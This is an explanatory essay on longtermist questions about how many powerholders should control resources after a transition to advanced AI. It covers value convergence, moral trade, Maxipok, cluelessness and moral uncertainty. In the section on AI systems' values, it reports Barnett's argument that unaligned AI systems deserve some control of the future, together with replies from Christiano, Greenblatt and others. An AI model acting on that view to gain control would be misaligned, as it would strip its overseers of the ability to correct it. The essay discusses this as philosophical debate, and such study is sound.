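The gains level off once there is probably at least one bidder, which happens when n is around 1/(p + q), or close to 1/q if rivals are much more common than bodhisattvas. Beyond this point, extra powerholders bring in bodhisattvas and rivals in the same proportion as before, so they make the outcome more predictable but no better on average. If the two types are equally common, bodhisattvas have an even chance of getting everything or nothing when there is one bidder, but almost certainly get about half when there are a thousand.

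Forethought thinks rivals and bodhisattvas might be about equally common, because both have to care about distant galaxies, but it is unsure how common either is. Averaged over that uncertainty, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds a similar amount of expected value until there are about 100,000 or a million of them, and then the gains stop. If more than a tenth of powerholders are rivals, a few bodhisattvas make hardly any difference.

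### A world where most people are rivals

Diversity could still help in a world of rivals if they share some weaker concern. For example, each might most want copies of herself but also care a little about other beings being happy. Forethought calls something that many people value in this way a moral public good. In its model, person i's well-being is

u_i = x_i + m × y

where x_i is what she spends on her private goal, y is what everyone together spends on the public good, and m is how much she values a unit of public spending relative to a unit of private spending.

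Suppose 100 people have one unit of resources each, and m is 0.02. If they all pursue their private goals, each gets 1. If they all contribute to the public good instead, each gets 100 × 0.02, or 2. With only 40 people, each would get 0.8 by contributing, so they would refuse. A deal in which everyone contributes therefore needs at least 1/m people, or 50 here.

The agreement also needs enforcement, because each of the 100 would do better still if the other 99 contributed and she did not. She would then get 1 + 99 × 0.02, or 2.98. The model therefore applies only if a government or binding contracts can hold very large numbers of powerholders to an agreement.

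Forethought guesses that m is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between one millionth and one. Ten powerholders would then be enough for a deal in a sixth of cases, a thousand in half, and a million in all. Concerns much weaker than one millionth may not exist, since a person could hardly tell them apart from indifference.

Forethought also warns that more people could make rival deals easier. In its example, ten people from ten countries each value national glory at 80 per cent of their private goal and a shared good at 11 per cent. They agree to fund the shared good because it gives each of them 10 × 0.11, or 1.1, compared with 1 from spending on their private goals. Forethought says that with two people from each country, the pairs would fund national glory instead. But by the same arithmetic, glory would give each person 2 × 0.8, or 1.6, while the shared good would give 20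 × 0.11, or 2.2. The pairs would therefore choose glory only if it were much harder to get twenty people to agree than two.

### Better reflection

Powerholders can also change each other's minds. A dictator who seizes power alone might have only flatterers and obedient AI systems to talk to, while a few dozen people with equal power and different views could challenge each other. Forethought therefore expects most of the benefit of such challenges to come from moving from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred. A coup by an AI company's staff together with government officials would be better in this respect than a coup by either group alone. But the benefit disappears if powerholders retreat into separate circles of admirers.

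Having more powerholders might help because some of them might defend rare values. Suppose most moral views concern conscious experience, but some other kind of good also matters and only a few people have noticed it. A powerholder in that minority could use AI systems to develop the idea and persuade the others. People without power could try too, but they might lack the computers to do this, and the powerful might not listen.

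A very curious powerholder could replace all these champions by instructing AI systems to make the best case for every known moral view and invent millions more. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 people would do this. If that is right, adding powerholders beyond about 10,000 would bring little benefit.

### Destroyers

A larger group is also more likely to include someone who would ruin the future for everyone else. Such a destroyer might start a wasteful race to grab space or set off a physical process that destroys the universe. Some might want this for its own sake, and others might threaten it to extort concessions.

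Forethought adds destroyers to the model of bodhisattvas and rivals by assuming that a single one reduces the value of the future to zero. If each powerholder is a destroyer with probability d, the expected value becomes

p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)^n − (1 − d − p − q)^n]

The term in square brackets is the probability that the group has at least one bidder for distant space and no destroyers. With p and q at 1 in 10,000 and d at 1 in a million, the expected value peaks at 48 per cent of the maximum, with about 26,500 powerholders. It falls to 18 per cent with a million powerholders and is close to zero with ten million. If destroyers are as common as bodhisattvas, the expected value peaks at only 19 per cent, with about 5,500 powerholders.

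Forethought makes what it calls a wild guess that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people are destroyers, which puts the turning point at about 10,000 powerholders. It gives this model less weight than the others because it doubts that one person could do so much damage. The other powerholders could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment. If a single person could destroy everything, the model would be a strong argument against sharing power among all eight billion people, but a better response would be to prevent anyone from having that ability.

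### How far to trust the numbers

Taking the models together, Forethought puts the best number of powerholders between 10,000 and a million. It warns that this range is very sensitive to parameters that are hard to estimate, such as how many people would reach the right values on reflection. The author's best guess is that the true optimum is higher, because the models leave out fairness and assume that twice the resources can always do twice as much good. If the right values have diminishing returns instead, sharing resources among more people is probably better.

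The range also assumes that powerholders differ as much as people picked at random from the world's population. People who seize power together are likely to be much more alike. If 10,000 powerholders belong to ten groups and everyone in a group has the same values, the chance that at least one is a bodhisattva falls from 63 to 0.1 per cent, the same as for ten people picked at random.

Forethought concludes that preventing coups by small groups is more urgent than preventing more diffuse concentration, such as rising wealth inequality. This follows from the models because most of the benefits come before the number reaches a million. But the models can't show that inequality among millions of owners is harmless to the billions who own nothing, whose main complaint would be about fairness.

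### When people might come to agree

If everyone with power would eventually agree on what is good and pursue it, rule by a dictator could turn out as well as power shared among a million people. MacAskill and Moorhouse examine this possibility in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) and report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought a dictator would probably work out what is good and do it.

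For this to happen, most people with power would have to reach the same moral view, and that view would have to be accurate and motivate them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think all of this is unlikely, even if nothing prevents people from reflecting freely.

People agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these help with almost any goal. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values people getting what they want would both build hospitals today. With far better technology, the first might create minds in constant bliss with few wishes of their own, and the second might find such minds nearly worthless. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. People who start together are still close after ten metres, but after a hundred miles, small differences in direction take them far apart.

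Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Apparent moral progress is weak evidence too, because modern people judge the past by modern values, so history will look like progress to them whether or not those values are right. Many past reforms happened because mistreated people protested, but chickens can't protest, and a company could design digital workers that never complain.

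Superintelligent advisers could correct factual errors and bad reasoning, but people would still start from different intuitions and could choose advisers who share those intuitions. People might also ignore the advice. For example, someone might buy their partner a birthday present even though they suspect that, after endless reflection, they would conclude they should give the money to strangers.

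MacAskill and Moorhouse then consider whether there are objective moral facts. If there are, people might discover them but find them so strange that few would want to act on them. If there are none, there may be nothing to draw different people to the same view. Even two people who want to maximise happiness might disagree about which experiences count as the happiest and what kind of brain produces them most efficiently.

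Current giving is weak evidence against the earlier argument that very rich people would devote almost everything to moral ends. Billionaires own about 16 trillion dollars, which would earn 800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about 50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. People far richer than today's billionaires might behave differently, but they would also have more ways to spend money on themselves.

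These arguments count more against exact agreement than against rough agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse give them so much weight because they assume that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the possible value. Someone who thinks that any free, rich and peaceful civilisation is nearly as good as possible can be much more optimistic, because people already agree on most of what that would take.

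### When trade can replace agreement

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade. Even if only a minority has the right values, its members can buy what they want from people who care less about those things, much as a collector of Roman coins can get most of the coins he wants while owning a tiny share of the world's wealth.

Suppose the nearby world holds 1 per cent of all resources and distant space holds the other 99 per cent. A preserver wants to keep the nearby world as it is, so she gives 95 points to controlling all of it and 5 to controlling all of distant space. An expander cares only about the quantity of resources, so he gives 1 point to the nearby world and 99 to distant space. Each gets points for a region in proportion to the share of it they control.

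If each starts with half of both regions, each has 50 points. If they trade so that she gets the whole nearby world and he gets all of distant space, she has 95 points and he has 99. Both then get nearly everything they want without changing their minds.

The expander can do well even from a weak position. If he starts with 1 per cent of both regions, he has 1 point and she has 99. She will trade up to about a fifth of distant space for the last 1 per cent of the nearby world, so he could end up with almost 20 points. How much he gets depends on how well each bargains.

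If the preserver is replaced by someone who wants distant space to stay empty and, like the expander, cares about each region in proportion to its size, every galaxy one side gains is a loss to the other, and they have nothing to trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this problem whenever both sides want as many resources as possible and have very particular uses for them. Two believers who want to fill space with temples to different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, even though the believers' goals are superficially similar.

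People who want the same resources for different purposes can sometimes use them for both at once. If one side values bliss and the other values wisdom, they could build a society whose members are both blissful and wise. If each side thinks this society is 90 per cent as good as its own ideal, each side's score rises from 50 points to 90.

The gains from trade therefore depend on how many people have unlimited goals. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if one person in a thousand has the right altruistic values, such people make up one in a hundred of those with unlimited goals. This implies that about a tenth of all people have unlimited goals, far more than in Forethought's main example of bodhisattvas and rivals. In the last column of the earlier table, where a tenth are rivals, the expected value never exceeds 0.1 per cent. Forethought's two sets of guesses lead to very different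 conclusions about how much a few good people could achieve through trade.

### Threats, majorities and timing

A person can also gain resources by threatening what others care about. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he pays her. Whether he pays or refuses, he would probably have preferred a world without Alice. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that people with the right values would be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing.

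Threats that people carry out are worse still. Suppose a unit of resources spent on harm does a hundred times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. If people spend 1 of every 100 units on carrying out threats and the other 99 well, they do 100 units of harm and only 99 of good. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they have not studied threats closely, and they doubt that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevents threats. Since adding powerholders adds people who might make threats, estimates of the best number of powerholders should include this harm. Forethought's models include it only for threats to destroy everything.

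Majority rule can also block trade. In the example above, preservers would sell distant space to expanders if they could bargain, but a majority of preservers might vote to ban settling it. A world could then have many outlooks with equal votes and still lose most of what a minority would have paid for.

The timing of a bargain also matters, because people who are still fairly poor may gladly give up distant galaxies in exchange for comfort and safety nearby. Once they have all the comfort they want, they may start to want galaxies too. This favours early agreements, but people who sign early have had less time to work out what they value.

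MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. After considering the arguments about trade and convergence, he raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent.

### Sharing power among people who all disagree with you

In a world with 10,000 powerholders, most people would not be one of them, and some people's values would not be shared by any powerholder. Carlsmith doubts that dividing power among others would help someone in that position. His doubt starts from value fragility, the idea that if one agent does all it can to shape the future to suit its values, another agent with only slightly different values may find the result nearly worthless.

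Suppose a single AI would turn the universe into paperclips. If ten AIs divide the universe instead, and the other nine make staples and drawing pins, someone who wanted happy people is no better off. Having more powerholders makes it more likely that one of them shares your values, but if only an exact match will do, the chance that any given powerholder matches could be far lower than 1 in a million.

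Powerful agents who have to live with each other might restrain each other, so that nobody pushes their goals to the extreme. Carlsmith finds this idea worth exploring but can't think of a convincing example, and it isn't obvious why the result would be better for the person left out. He also notes that value fragility is unproven. People with fairly similar values often want similar things until they pursue them to extremes, so a future in which nobody does that might suit many people who had no part in making it.

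Powerholders might also care a little about what other people want. If they gave a thousandth of all resources to people without power, the easygoers among them could have nearly everything they wanted. A bodhisattva without power would get only a thousandth of the resources, so this generosity would do much more to protect most people's hopes than to protect the most ambitious ones.

### Telling two values apart

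The number of values we count depends on how finely we divide outlooks. Eight billion people have eight billion outlooks if any difference is enough, but there may be only a few dozen if we count broad traditions. Whether people agree about policy is also an unreliable guide to whether they share values. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, while someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied wishes agree about hospitals but want very different futures.

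A reasonable reply is to compare what people would do with large amounts of resources if they agreed about the facts. We could ask two people to rate how good each other's ideal future would be, as a percentage of their own. If both say 95 per cent, we lose little by counting them as having one outlook, but if both say 5 per cent, they clearly have two. This test puts the two temple-builders in different groups, as it should. But nobody can yet answer the question reliably, because people don't know what they would want after reflection or with technology that doesn't exist.

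### Cruel values

A person who wants others to suffer adds one to the count of surviving values, just as a person who wants to cure disease does. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad raise a similar objection to aligning AI with human preferences. They argue that some humans are sadists, so it is far from obvious that human preferences are the right target.

Defenders of the count could exclude cruel outlooks, but then somebody has to decide which outlooks are cruel. That person could be wrong, or could use the power to get rid of opponents. One reason to want many outlooks was to insure against such mistakes.

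Restricting actions is safer than excluding people. A sadist could keep his vote and his share of resources, but the law would stop him from creating beings to torture. The other powerholders shouldn't rely on paying him to refrain, because paying would show everyone that threats are profitable. This approach works if a legal system can enforce a short list of prohibitions across all the space that people settle. With a long list, a majority could again ban whatever it dislikes.

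### Equal numbers and unequal shares

A count of surviving values is a thousand both in a world where a thousand outlooks have equal resources and in one where a single outlook has 90 per cent and 999 others share the rest. A better measure might be the effective number of outlooks, which is 1 divided by the sum of their squared resource shares. It is a thousand in the equal world and about 1.2 in the unequal one.

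A small share of wealth can be enough for some purposes. The expander in the trade example started with 1 per cent and could end up with a fifth of distant space, and a champion for a neglected idea needs only enough resources to develop it and get others to consider it. Shares matter most when the parties want the same resources. A bodhisattva with a thousandth as much wealth as her only rival would get about a thousandth of distant space. Counting surviving values without weighting them by wealth is therefore most useful where trade works well and most misleading among rivals.

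### Whether AI systems' values count

AI systems with their own outlooks might hold some of the power after the transition. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Barnett says he is happy to grant unaligned AI systems "some control of the future", just as he would grant it to human children who don't share his exact values. He expects such systems to be conscious and to have learned many moral concepts from human writing. He considers it arbitrary to favour human values over theirs.

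Barnett calls human extinction an unimaginable tragedy, but denies that it would destroy all future value, because a civilisation of AI systems could continue. He also has a stake in the debate, since he later co-founded a company that critics say speeds up AI development.

One of Barnett's readers replied with a quote from Christiano that weakens the argument. Christiano distinguishes being able to suffer from having preferences that it would be good to satisfy. We might owe an AI kind treatment because it can suffer, but that wouldn't make it good for the AI to shape the galaxies. Christiano thinks the long-run future depends mostly on the preferences.

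Barnett's best response is that people rarely apply this test to humans. Humans run factory farms, have fought wars and kept slaves, and spend most of their money on themselves and their families. Someone who trusts humanity because it could improve should explain why AI systems couldn't improve too. One reader replied that we at least know humans are conscious and capable of moral concern, and that we should find out whether AI systems are before handing them power.

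In the same discussion, Greenblatt denied that his caution came from favouring his own species. He would be about as happy with a society of very strange aliens who had something like altruism and moral thought as with a society of humans, but quite unhappy with a society of humans who cared only about making paperclips. Barnett suspects that people still overestimate how thoughtful humans and aliens would be compared with AI systems. Carlsmith, discussing a similar accusation from Hanson, rejects parts of it but thinks it points to a real discomfort about trying to control which values steer the future.

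The model of bodhisattvas and rivals gives a way to state the disagreement. Suppose 1 in 10,000 humans are bodhisattvas and another 1 in 10,000 are rivals, so the expected value levels off at 50 per cent. If an equal number of AI systems also gain power, and 1 in 100,000 of them are bodhisattvas and 1 in 1,000 are rivals, the value count doubles but the expected value falls to about 9 per cent. If instead 1 in 1,000 of the AI systems are bodhisattvas and 1 in 10,000 are rivals, the expected value rises to about 85 per cent. Nobody has measured these rates for humans, and the AI systems don't exist yet.

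A count that includes AI systems is also easy to manipulate. A company could train a million systems with slightly different goals, much as the lawyer in Hanson's example could win elections by copying herself. Fixing the total share of resources for AI systems in advance would remove most of the incentive to do this, though people would still have to agree on the share.

People can give AI systems more power later, but may be unable to take back power they have already given. Barnett objects that the same reasoning would have supported delaying the industrial revolution. His objection is somewhat persuasive against waiting forever, but much less so against learning what AI systems want before giving them a lasting share of power. In the meantime, people could protect AI systems from suffering without giving them any control over distant galaxies.

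## Comparing the criteria when facts and ethics are uncertain

Choosing a plan by how many people survive can lead to the opposite choice from choosing by how many values survive. Three hypothetical transitions, each starting with eight billion people and leaving out births, show how.

Transition A happens soon. It has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and otherwise one group controls nearly all resources. B comes 20 years later, after 1.2 billion people have died of ordinary causes. It has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone left, and otherwise control is broadly shared. C also happens soon. It is certain to kill half of humanity but has no chance of killing everyone, and the survivors share control broadly. The table assumes that the group in A has one outlook and that broad control leaves 10,000 outlooks with some resources.

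| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths if humanity survives | None | 1.2 billion | 4 billion |
| Extinction risk | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Control if humanity survives | One group | Broad | Broad |
| Expected survivors | 7.2 billion | 6.46 billion | 4 billion |
| Expected value count | 0.9 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The survivor count ranks A first, B second and C last. Extinction risk and the value count both give the reverse order.

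Small changes in the numbers can change these rankings. A has more expected survivors than B only if A's extinction risk is below 19.25 per cent. At 20 per cent, A has 6.4 billion expected survivors, which is fewer than B. Nobody has launched a superintelligence before, so an estimate of 10 per cent could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2 or 38 per cent should also use 20 per cent, even though A has more expected survivors than B if the risk is 2 per cent. Making B safer would not move it ahead of A if A's risk is 10 per cent, because B has only 6.8 billion survivors even with no extinction risk.

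On the value count, A comes last however safe it is. C comes first, but B would overtake it if the deaths in C eliminated more than 500 of the 10,000 outlooks. That could easily happen if the disaster struck one part of the world much harder than the rest.

The ranking by extinction risk depends on what happens after the transition. In a 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, MacAskill said that many people who worry about existential risk favour concentrating power, and that this is "not an insane view". If many groups could each build a misaligned AI or a deadly pathogen, reducing the number of groups reduces the danger. If the group in A prevents all later catastrophes, while broad control in B leaves a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year for a century, B's total risk is about 14 per cent, higher than A's.

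MacAskill still favours spreading power, because he thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong values. He also considers a compromise in which several democracies build superintelligence together. If each of five countries independently had a 20 per cent chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five did would be about 1 in 3,000. The real chance would be higher because the same technology would tempt all their leaders, but each country would have a reason to stop the shared AI from helping with a coup in any of the others.

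### How people die

In the survivor count, an 85-year-old who dies of heart failure while waiting for B counts the same as a child killed in C. The ranking changes if we count only the people whom the transition itself kills. B is then best, with 0.34 billion expected deaths, followed by A with 0.8 billion and C with 4 billion.

The philosopher Émile Torres separates the question of how bad the process of dying out is from the question of whether it is also bad that nobody exists afterwards. On the total view, the absence of future people is by far the greater loss. Torres holds, with some qualifications, that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it causes. If humanity slowly disappeared because everyone freely decided not to have children, Torres would see nothing bad in that, but someone who holds the total view could consider it a catastrophe.

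Torres still thinks an extinction that killed eight billion people would be the worst possible catastrophe, simply because it would have the most victims. It could also bring extra suffering, because people in a disaster often console themselves with the thought that others will carry on. If they knew that nobody would, their last weeks could be far more hopeless.

On Torres's view, we can't compare A with C until we know how the deaths happen. An instant, painless extinction in A would be less bad than one in which people starve over several years, although both have the same effect on the survivor count and the long-run future. C also looks much worse on this view than on a ranking by extinction risk, because it is certain to kill four billion people and the lives it makes possible later don't compensate for those deaths.

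Deciding which deaths count as early is difficult. If medicine developed with AI could have kept the 85-year-old alive for centuries, her death while waiting for B is early too, and counting it moves the ranking back towards A.

### The case for and against Maxipok

Bostrom's Maxipok rule is to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. If extinction is the only such catastrophe in the table, the rule favours C, despite its four billion deaths, because C is the only transition certain to leave someone alive. But the group in A could also cause an existential catastrophe without killing anyone, by permanently wasting most of the future's potential. If there is an even chance of this when extinction is avoided, A's total risk of existential catastrophe is 55 per cent instead of 10.

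Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, objects that the rule ignores differences between the futures in which humanity avoids catastrophe. If B's future is worth 100 when humanity survives, B is worth 95 in expectation. C is better than B only if its future is worth more than 95, and a society that has just lost half its people might easily fall short of that. A is better than B only if rule by one group leads to a future worth at least 105.6.

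These differences in quality could matter more than survival. MacAskill thinks humanity has a better than 80 per cent chance of surviving this century without an existential catastrophe, but he expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible futures. If the figures were exactly 80 and 10 per cent, removing all the risk would add 2 per cent of that value in expectation. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 per cent, 36 times as much. Raising the quality of surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing the risk.

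This comparison measures how much there is to gain but not how much anyone can achieve. MacAskill thinks the best argument against his view is that the long-run future is hard to improve, and he claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

Maxipok would be a good guide if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, because people could then improve the future only by making the good kind more likely. Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would improve until they were close to the ideal. The earlier doubts about whether powerful people would come to agree on what is good count against this suggestion.

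Futures could also divide sharply if there were a limit to how good things can get. In one very good future, a hundred billion happy and free people live on a restored Earth, with no war and hardly any suffering. Few of us would give up a guarantee of that future for a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better. This suggests that such a future is already close to the limit, and that many different civilisations could get that close.

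But suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit. If a future full of people in agony became ten times larger, it would seem about ten times worse. Humanity could eventually reach about 10^22 star systems, so on this view the worst possible future would be vastly more bad than the best one is good. Even a tiny chance of it would then make human survival bad in expectation. A person who accepted this might want humanity to die out, which is the opposite of what Maxipok recommends.

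A third possibility is that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than almost any other. A future would then be nearly worthless unless people chose that use. The evidence is thin, and Forethought leaves the question open. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But our sense of brightness or loudness rises much more slowly than the light or sound itself, and pleasure may work the same way.

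It argues that futures could still have intermediate value even if one use of resources is far better than the rest, because different groups may control different parts of space. If the people who choose the best use hold 30 per cent of the resources, the future achieves about 30 per cent of its potential. Their share could also be 10 or 60 per cent. This is especially relevant to B, where many groups hold resources.

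Defenders of Maxipok can argue that a rule of thumb is useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. Critics who want to replace it need a rule that would lead to better choices in practice. Rival governments can agree that nobody should cause human extinction, but each could use a rule about improving the distribution of power as an excuse to seek more power for itself.

Maxipok can also be a good rule even if some futures are neither almost perfect nor almost worthless. Suppose most permanent mistakes either do little harm or destroy more than 90 per cent of the future's potential. The second kind would count as existential catastrophes, so people who followed the rule would already be trying to prevent them. The imaginary world government that made the future 5 per cent worse would be an unusual case. If thousands of independent groups divided space between them, the good and bad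 ones might average out, and survival would be the main thing anyone could influence.

This defence works well for policies that reduce extinction risk without obviously affecting who holds power, such as better monitoring for new pathogens. It is much less convincing for the choice between A and B, where a main difference is who ends up in control.

### Whether we can know the long-run effects

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have known this, and Lenman argued that all of us are in a similar position. What we do affects who meets and who has children, and the effects keep spreading for centuries, so we can foresee only a tiny part of the consequences.

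One reply is that unforeseen effects are as likely to be good as bad, so we can ignore them. The philosopher Hilary Greaves thinks this is reasonable for acts like helping someone across the road, where we have no more reason to expect later disasters from helping than from walking past. But in some cases, which she calls complex cluelessness, we have serious reasons on both sides and no sensible way to weigh them.

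The choice between A and B seems to be an example of this. Broad control allows moral trade and exposes powerful people to criticism, but it also gives more people the chance to start a war or destroy what others value. B has the higher expected value if its surviving futures are worth more than 94.7 per cent as much as A's. Someone who thinks any ratio from half to three times as good is reasonable can't say whether B meets that condition. For that person, the value count gives no guidance if the only reason to care about it is the long-run effects of broad control.

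The philosopher David Thorstad raises a related doubt in *The scope of longtermism*. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of the paper, there are few established examples of events with long-term effects, and some of these effects may have other explanations. The events also tended to have large effects at the time, as forced labour in colonial Peru did. If we can't predict whether an act will turn out enormously good or bad, the two possibilities cancel out in expectation.

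Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but eventually settles in one slot. If advanced AI makes lock-in possible, the distribution of power when lock-in happens could matter for far longer than any earlier one. Lenman's problem would then be much less serious for this one effect, because the effect would last for a known reason instead of spreading through countless accidents.

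This is a fairly good answer to the claim that nothing lasts, provided AI becomes as capable and reliable as the argument assumes. It is a weaker answer to Greaves, because we can know that something will last without knowing whether it is good. If we have no idea whether A or B leads to better values, the choice matters more when those values will be permanent, but we still have no basis for making it.

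Forethought responds that people who want to prevent an AI takeover for the sake of the long-run future already make this kind of judgement. A misaligned AI would probably build its own civilisation, so they must think that civilisation would be worse than a human one. The case for preventing extinction also depends on what would come afterwards. The author puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than 50 per cent if humans died out but most other mammals survived. He puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of space at about 50 per cent. If both chances are exactly 50 per cent, our part of space stays empty in only a quarter of cases. If the replacements would be as good as humanity, preventing extinction is then worth 75 per cent less than it first appears.

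This shows that Maxipok needs predictions about values too, but it could also be a reason to doubt both kinds of prediction. Some predictions are also easier than others. We have more reason to think that a sadistic dictator would harm the future than to think that 10,000 outlooks are better than 9,500. The reply therefore gives some support to ranking B above A, especially if the group in A seized power by force, but almost none to ranking C above B.

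Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* points out that values could stop changing in two different ways. A single immortal power could take over and forbid change, or competition could continue until the values best at spreading had displaced the rest. Who holds power at the start matters a great deal in the first case. In the second, A, B and C might all end up with much the same values, and the starting distribution would matter only until the competition ended.

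Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* he treats lock-in as a weak point of that argument. Someone who doubts that lock-in will happen at all still has reasons to care who controls advanced AI during the first few centuries, but the length of the future no longer makes those reasons outweigh everything else.

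### Acting when unsure which ethical view is right

Someone unsure whether to accept the person-affecting view or the total view could give each view a probability, work out how good each option is according to each, and choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average. This is difficult because it requires a common scale for the two views. Forethought lists several ways to construct one and notes that philosophers don't agree on which is right, or even on whether such comparisons make sense.

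One way to compare the theories is to score the best transition under each theory at 100 and the worst at 0. If the person-affecting score depends only on survivors, A scores 100, B scores 77 and C scores 0. If the total view treats all surviving futures as equally good, A scores 0, B scores 50 and C scores 100. With even odds on the two theories, B averages 63 and the others average 50 each. B has the highest average when the probability of the person-affecting view is between about 39 and 68 per cent. C has the highest below that range, and A has the highest above it.

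Another way is to assume that the theories give the same value to one thing, such as saving a life today. The total view then has far more at stake, because it also counts future people. If human survival leads to a trillion future lives, C wins whenever the total view has more than about a 5 per cent chance of being right. With a thousand times as many future lives, a 0.005 per cent chance is enough. Forethought objects that this method gives too much weight to any theory on which an enormous amount is at stake. There can always be a more extreme theory with even more at stake, so the calculation may never reach a stable result.

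**A moral parliament**, which Bostrom proposed in 2009, limits the influence of such theories. Each ethical view sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely we think it is to be true, and the delegates bargain and vote. Suppose 45 delegates count survivors, 45 care about extinction risk, and 10 want the transition itself to kill as few people as possible. Only the last group ranks B first, but B still wins. It beats A by 55 votes to 45 because only the first group prefers A, and it beats C by 55 to 45 because only the second group prefers C.

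With simple majority voting, 51 delegates who shared a view could ignore all the others. Bostrom therefore suggested that delegates should bargain as if their share of the votes were only their chance of winning. For example, 60 delegates might want to minimise extinction risk while 40 count survivors. On the first group's scale, a 60 per cent chance of C is worth 60 and B is worth only 50, so they would reject B. The second group could offer to spend more on safety during the 20-year wait. If this cut B's extinction risk from 5 to 3 per cent, B would be worth 70 to the first group and 81 to the second, and both would accept it.

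The parliament is a thought experiment, and its result can change with the bargaining rules. The result also depends on which views are represented and how many delegates each has, so the original uncertainty remains. The parliament's main practical advantage is that it encourages people to look for a better version of B before choosing among the three transitions as they stand.

**Keeping options open** means choosing the path that leaves people most able to correct their mistakes. MacAskill's idea of viatopia is a version of this. In the Wiblin interview, he compares it to the convention that wrote the United States Constitution, which set up a way of making decisions and left many of them to later generations. Forethought's suggestions include international agreements that expire unless countries renew them, and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space.

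By this standard A does badly, because everyone else loses the power to correct the group in control. C preserves humanity's options, but the four billion people it kills lose all of theirs. B is the only transition that allows 20 years of learning before anyone has to launch. Suppose tests during that time have a 90 per cent chance of showing that the extinction risk is 1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of showing that it is 41 per cent. The average is 5 per cent, as in the table. If the world refuses to launch after the worse result, the overall risk from launching falls to 0.9 per cent.

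However, 1.2 billion people die because of the wait. Waiting is also useful only if people would change their plans depending on the test results. If competition between companies or countries leads someone to launch after 20 years whatever the tests show, B still has a 5 per cent risk and the extra information is of very little use. Open options also include bad ones, since a society that can reverse everything can abolish its protections for minorities.

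### Changing direction instead of choosing one criterion

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, ask how superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever those priorities are now, instead of choosing a single ethical standard. For example, one person might rate the importance of economic equality at 2 out of 10 and another at 8. If the new circumstances give both a reason to add 1, they still disagree about how much equality matters, but they can support the same change in policy. The paper calls this a "vector field" approach, because a vector field assigns a direction to every starting point.

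**Allocation.** The paper sets three requirements for how the world shares the benefits. The first is that everyone exposed to the risk gets some of the benefits. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the extinction risk, so fairness requires that she benefit if things go well. In A, she has a 10 per cent chance of being killed by a project she never agreed to. Nobody can compensate her after an extinction, so the group would have to share its benefits with her if she survives.

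The second requirement is that a small part of the resources go to inexpensive things that many people value and few oppose, such as basic welfare for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small amount. They calculate that if the world economy were 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017, 5 per cent of it could pay every person 40,000 dollars a year. In a world that rich, whether the owners give anything matters much more than whether they give 1 or 10 per cent.

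Spreading control across more groups makes it more likely that at least one will pay for everyone's basic welfare. Suppose each group has a 30 per cent chance of being generous enough to do so. With one group in charge, there is a 70 per cent chance that nobody pays. With ten independent groups that each have enough resources, the chance is about 3 per cent. But a single group that was certain to be generous would be enough, so this requirement supports B over A only while the group's intentions are in doubt.

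The third requirement is continuity, which means that institutions should stay stable enough for people to make and keep agreements, and that wealth and power shouldn't become needlessly concentrated or change hands at random. Bostrom and colleagues think most people have a selfish reason to want this while nobody knows who will develop superintelligence. Most of us would rather be sure of controlling our own lives than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling nobody's, including our own. A fails this requirement because it concentrates power, and C probably fails it too, since few institutions would work normally after half the population had died.

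**Population.** The table leaves out births, but advanced AI could make it possible to create new minds very quickly. The paper recommends safeguards against mistreating digital minds that can feel. Mistreatment might be easy to overlook because a mind running on a chip may have no face or voice to show distress, and developers might create many such minds by accident while training AI systems.

The paper also recommends that societies coordinate decisions about creating new people. Many countries support any child whose parents can't, but they could not afford to if a parent could make a million digital children in an afternoon. One solution is to require anyone who creates a mind to set aside enough money for it to live well. To stop people from winning elections by copying themselves, a democracy would have to limit the creation of new voters or deny some people an equal vote. It could,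 for instance, make parents split their vote with any new people they create.

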